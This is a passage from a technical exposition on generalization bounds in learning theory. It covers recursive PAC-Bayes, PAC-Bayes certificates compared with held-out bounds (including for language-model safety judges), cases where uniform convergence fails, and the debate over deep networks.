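Here π is the prior that the learner trained on S₁. We can bound its error L(π) in the same way as L(ρ), using a prior π₀ fixed before any data arrived. Relative to π₀, π is a posterior, which may depend on the sample, so the bound on L(π) can use all the data, including S₁. Only the bound on the bracketed term is restricted to S₂, and that term is easier to bound because it is a difference in losses.

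The recursion extends this to T parts:

1. The learner trains π₁ on S₁, then π₂ on S₂ with π₁ as the prior, and so on up to π_T, the final posterior.
2. An ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the whole sample covers L(π₁).
3. For each later t, a split-kl bound covers L(π_t) − c·L(π_(t−1)). It uses S_t and all the later parts, so S_t serves for both training and testing.
4. Each step gets δ/T, and the bound on L(π_t) is the bound from step 3 plus c times the bound on L(π_(t−1)).

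The learner must fix c for each step before using that step's data. It can also try several values of c, but the union bound over them loosens the guarantee. The difference in losses now takes four values (−c, 0, 1−c and 1), so Wu and colleagues first had to extend the split-kl inequality beyond three values.

They tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), each with 60,000 training images, and used c = 1/2 throughout. The methods with an informed prior used half of the data to learn it. The recursion split the data into parts, most of them twice the size of the one before. With eight parts, the first had 469 images and the last 30,000. The table gives averages over five runs.

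| Method | MNIST: test error | MNIST: bound | Fashion MNIST: test error | Fashion MNIST: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Informed prior | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Informed prior and excess loss | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 parts | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
| Recursive, 6 parts | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
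| Recursive, 8 parts | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two parts, the recursive bound is looser than the one from excess losses, probably because it includes half of the weak bound on the first rule. With eight parts, the first rule's bound is halved seven times, so on MNIST its value of 0.612 adds only 0.005 to the final bound. The divergence per test example also falls, from 0.031 at the second step to 0.0006 at the last, because each prior is already close to the posterior that replaces it.

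The improvement over earlier PAC-Bayes methods is large, but a held-out test would still give a tighter bound. If the learner held out 10,000 images and the resulting rule erred on 9.7% of them, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error by 0.109 instead of 0.158. An error of 9.7% is also high for MNIST, where ordinary neural networks get below 2%.

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) restates the recursive bound for general losses, for use in reinforcement learning.

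### Against held-out bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds should compare best with held-out bounds when data are scarce, because holding out a few examples then hurts training most. Andrew Foong and colleagues tested this in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), using samples of around 30 points from simulated one-dimensional problems. These problems are simple enough for a computer to search for the best prior and the best form of the bound. PAC-Bayes was competitive with held-out bounds based on the kl inequality, but the sharpest held-out bounds gave better guarantees.

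Part of the reason is that a held-out test can use exact binomial probabilities, and Wu and Seldin note that these don't extend to PAC-Bayes. The overhead also matters more in small samples. With 30 points, ln(2√n) is 2.4, almost as much as the 3.0 that 95% confidence adds.

Lamb and colleagues studied language-model judges, which label other models' responses as safe or unsafe. They compared PAC-Bayes certificates computed on the full training set with a kl bound from held-out data, varying the held-out share from 0.1% to 50%. Their PAC-Bayes bound puts all the posterior weight on one judge, so each certificate applies to that judge rather than to an average over judges. The bound includes a penalty that grows with the judge's description length.

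| Benchmark | Training examples | Share at which the held-out bound becomes tighter | That share in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | about 10% | about 80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | about 10% | about 130 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | about 1% | about 290 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | the two stay within 0.03 | – |

When only a small share of the data was held out for testing, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter on every benchmark, by as much as 0.27 on Egida. But 0.1% of Egida is less than one example, so the widest margins come from impractical splits. The held-out test gave a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes once it had somewhere between 80 and 300 examples. A team that holds out the conventional 10–20% of its data would usually get the tighter bound from its test.

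The certificate can still be useful for choosing a judge. Lamb and colleagues compared nine compressed versions of one model. Picking the version with the best certificate gave an average test error of 0.217 across the benchmarks, compared with 0.209 when they picked the version with the lowest error on a 10% held-out set. On Egida, the version picked by certificate had a certificate of 0.39, while the one picked by held-out error had a certificate of 0.57.

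A held-out bound can also certify judges that are too complicated for a certificate based on description length. On BeaverTails, standard fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a limited set of added weights, produced judges with descriptions of 0.8 to 28 million bits. Even with 300,000 examples, their PAC-Bayes bounds were all 1, which is uninformative. Yet these judges erred on about 14% of the test data, versus 16–21% for the most compressed judges, whose best certificate was 0.169. If a LoRA judge erred on 14% of 3,000 held-out examples (1% of the data), the kl bound would put its true error below 0.156.

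## Learning problems where simultaneous bounds fail or ask too much

A simultaneous bound is enough for learning, because if it holds with gap ε, the hypothesis with the lowest sample error has true error within 2ε of the lowest in the class. In binary classification with an arbitrary distribution, learning requires a simultaneous bound, but some learners need fewer examples than the bound suggests. In other problems, learning can succeed even when no simultaneous bound holds.

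### Why classification needs one

Call a class learnable if, for every ε and δ, some sample size works for all distributions. If H has infinite VC dimension, then for every n it shatters some set of 2n points. Labeling those points at random reproduces the birthday problem, where every learner has an expected true error of at least 1/4. But H contains a rule that labels all 2n points correctly, so H is not learnable. A learnable class must therefore have finite VC dimension, and then the VC bound holds for every distribution. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) describes the same equivalence for regression, where the fat-shattering dimension must be finite at every scale.

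Vapnik tried to extend the equivalence to general losses and noticed a trivial exception. Take any class, however rich, and add one hypothesis whose loss is lower than that of any other hypothesis on every example. A learner that minimizes sample error always picks it, so the gaps of the other hypotheses don't matter. Vapnik excluded such cases with a stricter definition of learning, under which minimization must still work after we remove all hypotheses with true error below any given level. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that there are also nontrivial exceptions.

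### Convex losses in many dimensions

The example problems come from stochastic convex optimization. A hypothesis is a vector w of length at most 1. Its loss on each data point is a convex function of w, and moving w changes the loss by at most the distance moved.

In one such problem, an example consists of one fair coin toss per coordinate, and the loss of w is its length after we erase every coordinate whose coin shows tails. A vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere has true error 1/2, but its sample error is 0 if coin j shows tails in all n examples. With 1,000 coordinates and ten examples, there is a 62% chance that this happens for some j, as with the thousand coins. With infinitely many coordinates, it happens with probability one for every n, so no simultaneous bound can hold.

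A learner could still return the zero vector, which has no loss. Adding the term 0.01 · Σ 2⁻ʲ(wⱼ − 1)² to the loss can mislead the learner, because this term shrinks slightly as the coordinates increase toward 1.

1. Infinitely many coordinates are erased in every example. If w is shorter than 1, lengthening it along one of them lowers the added term and costs nothing on the sample. So the w with the lowest sample error has length 1.
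2. Every vector of length 1 has true error of at least 1/2, because the average length after erasing is at least the length of the average vector, w/2.
3. The zero vector has true error 0.01.

Minimizing sample error therefore fails for every sample size, but stochastic gradient descent works. It starts with w at the zero vector and goes through the examples once. After each example, it subtracts 1/√n times the gradient of the loss on that example from w, then rescales w to length 1 if it is longer than that.

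1. Let w_t be the vector before the t-th example, and w* the best vector. By convexity, the step reduces the squared distance to w* by at least 2/√n times the excess loss of w_t over w* on that example, minus 1/n for overshooting.
2. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative. Adding up the n steps shows that the average excess loss is at most 1/√n.
3. Since w_t doesn't depend on the t-th example, that example tests it fairly, as in progressive validation. The expected true errors of the vectors therefore exceed that of w* by at most 1/√n on average. By convexity, the same holds for the average of the vectors.

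With 10,000 examples, the expected excess is at most 0.01 in any number of dimensions. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, call this rate well known.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that stability can play the role of the simultaneous bound. With bounded losses, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable learner comes close to minimizing sample error. A learner is stable, roughly, if replacing one example barely changes the loss of its output. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of w makes the minimizer stable, because replacing an example then changes its loss by at most 4/(λn). By the swapping argument used for differential privacy, the expected gap is also at most 4/(λn). The penalty itself adds at most λ/2, and the best λ gives a total of 2.83/√n, or 0.028 for 10,000 examples. In the coin problem, this λ gives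 a vector of length 1 a penalty of 0.014, which is more than the 0.01 by which that vector could reduce the added term.

When the number of coordinates D is finite, a simultaneous bound is possible but requires D/ε² examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a good learner needs 1/ε². Feldman proved in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that some problems require D/ε + 1/ε² examples before every minimizer of sample error does well. *The sample complexity of ERMs in stochastic convex optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2024) showed that this many examples are also enough. For D = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, these orders are ten million for the simultaneous bound, 110,000 for every minimizer to do well and 10,000 for a good learner. Carmon and colleagues use coins to explain why minimizers need fewer examples than the simultaneous bound. Telling a coin with bias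 1/2 − ε from one with bias 1/2 + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but telling bias ε from bias 2ε takes only about 1/ε. Convexity lets them reduce detecting a bad minimizer to the easier comparison.

### Hypotheses with undefined predictions

Simultaneous bounds can also fail in binary classification if we allow rules that are undefined on some inputs. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran introduced classes of such rules, called partial concept classes, in 2021. An undefined prediction always counts as an error, and the learner must return a rule that is defined everywhere. A typical example is a linear rule that is undefined near its boundary. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of points on which the class produces every labeling with all predictions defined. For linear rules undefined within 0.1 of the boundary, on inputs of length at most 1, d is of order 100, however many features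 there are.

For an example of this failure, let X be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the correct label always be "+". H contains the rule that predicts "+" everywhere and, for every finite set of points, the rule that predicts "+" on that set and is undefined elsewhere. No rule predicts "−", so d = 0. But for any sample, the rule defined only on the sampled points has sample error 0 and true error 1. A learner that picks this rule gets no information from it about how to label other points.

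Learning is still possible. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, November 2026) proves that order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice to come within ε of the best rule in H. This matches the bound for ordinary classes and removes a factor of log²(d/ε) from the d term of the 2021 bound. ChatGPT-6 Astra produced the first draft of the paper.

The proof changes how undefined predictions count in the Rademacher complexity. Ordinarily, each loss of 1 is multiplied by a random sign, so being undefined where the sign is positive increases a rule's total. Zou uses predictions of +1 and −1 instead of losses, and counts an undefined prediction as −1 whatever the sign. In the example above, the complexity of the losses is 1/2 and Zou's version is 0. In general, this version is at most of order √(d/n). That is too weak to give a simultaneous bound,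 but it is enough for a two-stage learner.

The first stage uses half of the data to build a score between −1 and 1 for every input x:

1. Flip each training label with some probability β, itself drawn at random between 0 and 1/2.
2. Count the fewest errors that a rule in H can make on the flipped data with x added as a "−", and subtract the fewest with x added as a "+". Average this difference over the random flips.
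3. Repeat with the first t training examples for every t, starting from none, and average the results.

Averaging over β links the score to the complexity. At β = 0, the fewest errors any hypothesis in H makes are counted on the true labels. At β = 1/2, they are counted on random labels, and the complexity measures this minimum. The differences in step 2 give the rate at which the minimum changes as β goes from 0 to 1/2. So if we leave out each example in turn and score it from the others, the average loss equals the lowest sample error in H plus half the complexity.

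The learner uses the validation half of the data only to turn the score into a yes-or-no rule. It predicts "+" when the score exceeds a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff with the fewest validation errors. Some cutoff must do at least as well as the score, because a random cutoff between −1 and 1 has exactly the score's loss on average. The score doesn't depend on the validation data, so the possible rules form a class of thresholds much like the one in the CDF problem. Zou's simultaneous bound for them is 7√(ln(e/δ)/n) for n validation examples, which doesn't depend on d. The learner therefore uses a simultaneous bound for the cutoffs but not for H. The construction is theoretical, since computing a score exactly means going through every pattern of flipped labels.

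### Voting beats the simultaneous rate

Suppose that some rule in an ordinary class H labels every example correctly. The simultaneous bound on the error rates of rules with no errors on the sample is of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n, and for some classes, including general linear rules, some of these rules have error rates that large. The known lower limit on a learner's error rate is smaller, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. In 2016 Steve Hanneke matched it with a majority vote over many classifiers, each trained to make no errors on a carefully chosen subsample.

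Voting helps because classifiers trained on different data rarely make the same mistakes. Take two of them, trained on separate blocks of m examples.

1. The first errs on a region of probability p, where p may be as large as order d ln(m/d)/m.
2. About pm examples of the second block fall in that region, and the second classifier labels all of them correctly. By the simultaneous bound inside the region, it errs on at most a fraction of order d ln(pm/d)/(pm) of it.
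3. Both therefore err on a set of probability of order d ln(pm/d)/m. For the largest p in step 1, ln(pm/d) is about ln ln(m/d).

For d = 10 and m = 10,000, this replaces a factor of 6.9 with 1.9. If p is already of order d/m, the logarithm in step 3 is a constant. Hanneke's algorithm is recursive, so the error bound for smaller votes gives a p of this order for the larger ones.

The simplest version trains three classifiers on three equal blocks and predicts by majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that its expected error is of order d/n, which no single error-minimizing classifier can guarantee. They also conjectured the matching high-probability bound, which Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*.

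The vote errs only where at least two classifiers err. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random block errs at x. The expected error of one classifier is the average of p(X), while the probability that two independent classifiers both err is the average of p(X)². Rawal and Zhivotovskiy show that p(X) exceeds a with probability at most of order d ln(e/a)/(am), again by applying a simultaneous bound inside the region where p(x) exceeds a. The average of p(X)² is at most the integral over a of 2a times this bound. The factor a cancels, which leaves a multiple of d/m. Bounding the average of p(X) uses the same integral without the 2a, and the remaining 1/a produces logarithms. For high confidence, they extend the argument to higher powers of the overlap.

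Suppose again that 1,500 points on a circle all have the same correct label, and that the learner mislabels the first point clockwise from the top that is missing from its sample. Trained on all 10,000 examples, it has an expected error of about 0.00057. If the examples are instead split into three blocks of 3,333, with one classifier trained on each, every classifier has an error of about 0.00067, but any given pair mislabels the same point only about 6% of the time. The expected error of their majority vote is therefore at most about 0.00012.

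Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is useful for its rate, but its constant of 10⁷ means that for d = 10 and 95% confidence it gives no information below 130 million examples. When even the best rule h* makes errors, the simultaneous bound has an extra factor of √ln(1/L(h*)), which matters only if L(h*) is small. According to Kontorovich and Larsen, other learners avoid this factor except when L(h*) is in a narrow range between d/n and d ln⁹(n/d)/n, where the optimal rate was still unknown in May 2026.

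### Estimators other than the average

Buescher and Kumar's smooth estimators can succeed where sample averages fail, and prior knowledge of the distribution can help even more. Suppose there are infinitely many hypotheses whose losses are independent fair coin tosses. For every n, some hypothesis has zero loss on all n examples, so the largest gap between sample average and expected loss is 1/2. But someone who knows the distribution can correctly estimate every expected loss as 1/2 without any data.

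Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, asked how much one must know for this to work. They treat countable classes, so the true errors form an infinite list of numbers. If the distribution belongs to a known countable family, the following estimator succeeds:

1. Write down the possible lists of true errors in some order, before seeing the data.
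2. Compute the sample errors of the first n hypotheses.
3. Among the first n lists, return the first that agrees with all these sample errors to within √(3 ln n/n).

By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the correct list passes with probability at least 1 − 2/n⁵. Each wrong list differs from the correct one on some hypothesis. Once n is large enough to include that hypothesis and to make the tolerance less than half the difference, the wrong list almost always fails. Only finitely many lists come before the correct one, so with probability one the estimator returns the correct list for all sufficiently large n. The union bound covers only n hypotheses, and the values for the infinitely many others come from prior knowledge of the family.

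The result gives no sample size in advance, because the n required depends on where the true list stands in the order. The method also extends to uncountable families if, for every ε, there is a countable set of lists such that every possible list is within ε of one of them. Devale and colleagues show that this condition isn't necessary. They also show that a countable union of estimable families is estimable, which settles a conjecture about unions of two such families.

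### The dispute over deep networks

Large neural networks can fit random labels perfectly, so a simultaneous bound for every function they can represent is useless. Many researchers responded by bounding only the smaller set of networks that training tends to find. Nagarajan and Kolter (*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, 2019) argued that this strategy can fail no matter how small the set is.

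They first noticed that, for five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, the test error fell like n^(−0.43) as the training set size n grew, while several published bounds rose like n^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. This is evidence against those particular bounds, but not yet against simultaneous bounds in general.

The argument against simultaneous bounds begins by making the class as small as possible. We discard any set of samples with total probability δ and keep only the hypotheses that the learner returns on the rest. A simultaneous bound must at least cover these hypotheses on the remaining samples. Now suppose that the learner's ĥ has a tiny true error, but that each sample S has a "bad" partner S′, with the same distribution as S, on which the ĥ trained on S is always wrong. If δ is at most 1/4, the discarded set is too small to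 contain a member of nearly every pair. Some S therefore remains together with its S′, and the gap between the true error of ĥ and its error on S′ is close to 1.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this happens for a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and D coordinates of random noise with total squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, with a minus sign for negative labels. For 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000, the classifier's output times the correct label, which is positive when the prediction is right, comes to about

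- 4 ± 1 on a new input, where 4 comes from the signal and ±1 is the standard deviation from the noise;
- 4 + 32 = 36 on a training input, because the classifier contains that input's own noise;
- 4 − 32 = −28 on a training input with its noise reversed.

The classifier's true error is about 0.004%. Reversing the noise in every example of the sample produces a sample S′ with the same distribution, and the classifier mislabels every example in S′. The smallest possible simultaneous bound is therefore nearly 1.

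They found the same pattern by experiment in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training data.

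None of this contradicts the necessity of simultaneous bounds in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this necessity applies to learning problems as a whole, whereas this result concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

More seriously, the result applies only to two-sided bounds. The classifier's error on S′ is much larger than its true error, but a learner only needs protection against rules whose true error is much larger than their training error. No hypothesis that remains in the construction is such a rule, because they all have small true error. Using this fact to prove a bound would be circular, though, since the bound is supposed to show that the true errors are small. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the limitation and reply that existing techniques bound both directions. They show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually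 stated in one direction, become nearly vacuous in their examples.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that direct bounds fail but apply a simultaneous bound to a surrogate q, a rule that resembles ĥ and depends less closely on the sample:

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ,S) = [L(ĥ) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L̂(q,S)] + [L̂(q,S) − L̂(ĥ,S)].

Only the middle bracket needs the simultaneous bound. In the paper's main example, inputs are strings of bits, and the learner errs only on strings that are missing from the sample but whose complement (the string with every bit flipped) is in it. With 1,000 examples of 40 bits, its true error is below one in a billion, but it errs on nearly all of the complemented sample. The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random. This leaves the expected true error unchanged and reduces the error on the complemented sample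 to about 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, the paper's bound on the original learner's expected gap is 0.007.

The paper also treats linear regression with more features than examples, where the fitted rule matches noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is the rule that the same method would learn from labels without noise. After a correction to the paper, the result requires the same conditions as the direct analysis by Bartlett and colleagues that inspired it. The simultaneous bound handles the surrogate, but the difference between the two rules doesn't vanish with more data and needs separate arguments. A surrogate q that ignores the sample entirely has zero gap on average, but this only moves all the difficulty into the other brackets.

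The reply therefore defends simultaneous bounds as one part of an explanation, and Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem about direct bounds still holds. The 2026 certificates described in earlier sections don't show which position is right. Göring and colleagues' certificate doesn't use a bound over a class, and Zhu and colleagues' uses one but covers only the compressed imitation of the original model. As with a surrogate, the imitation's guarantee doesn't extend to the original without a bound on how much the two differ.
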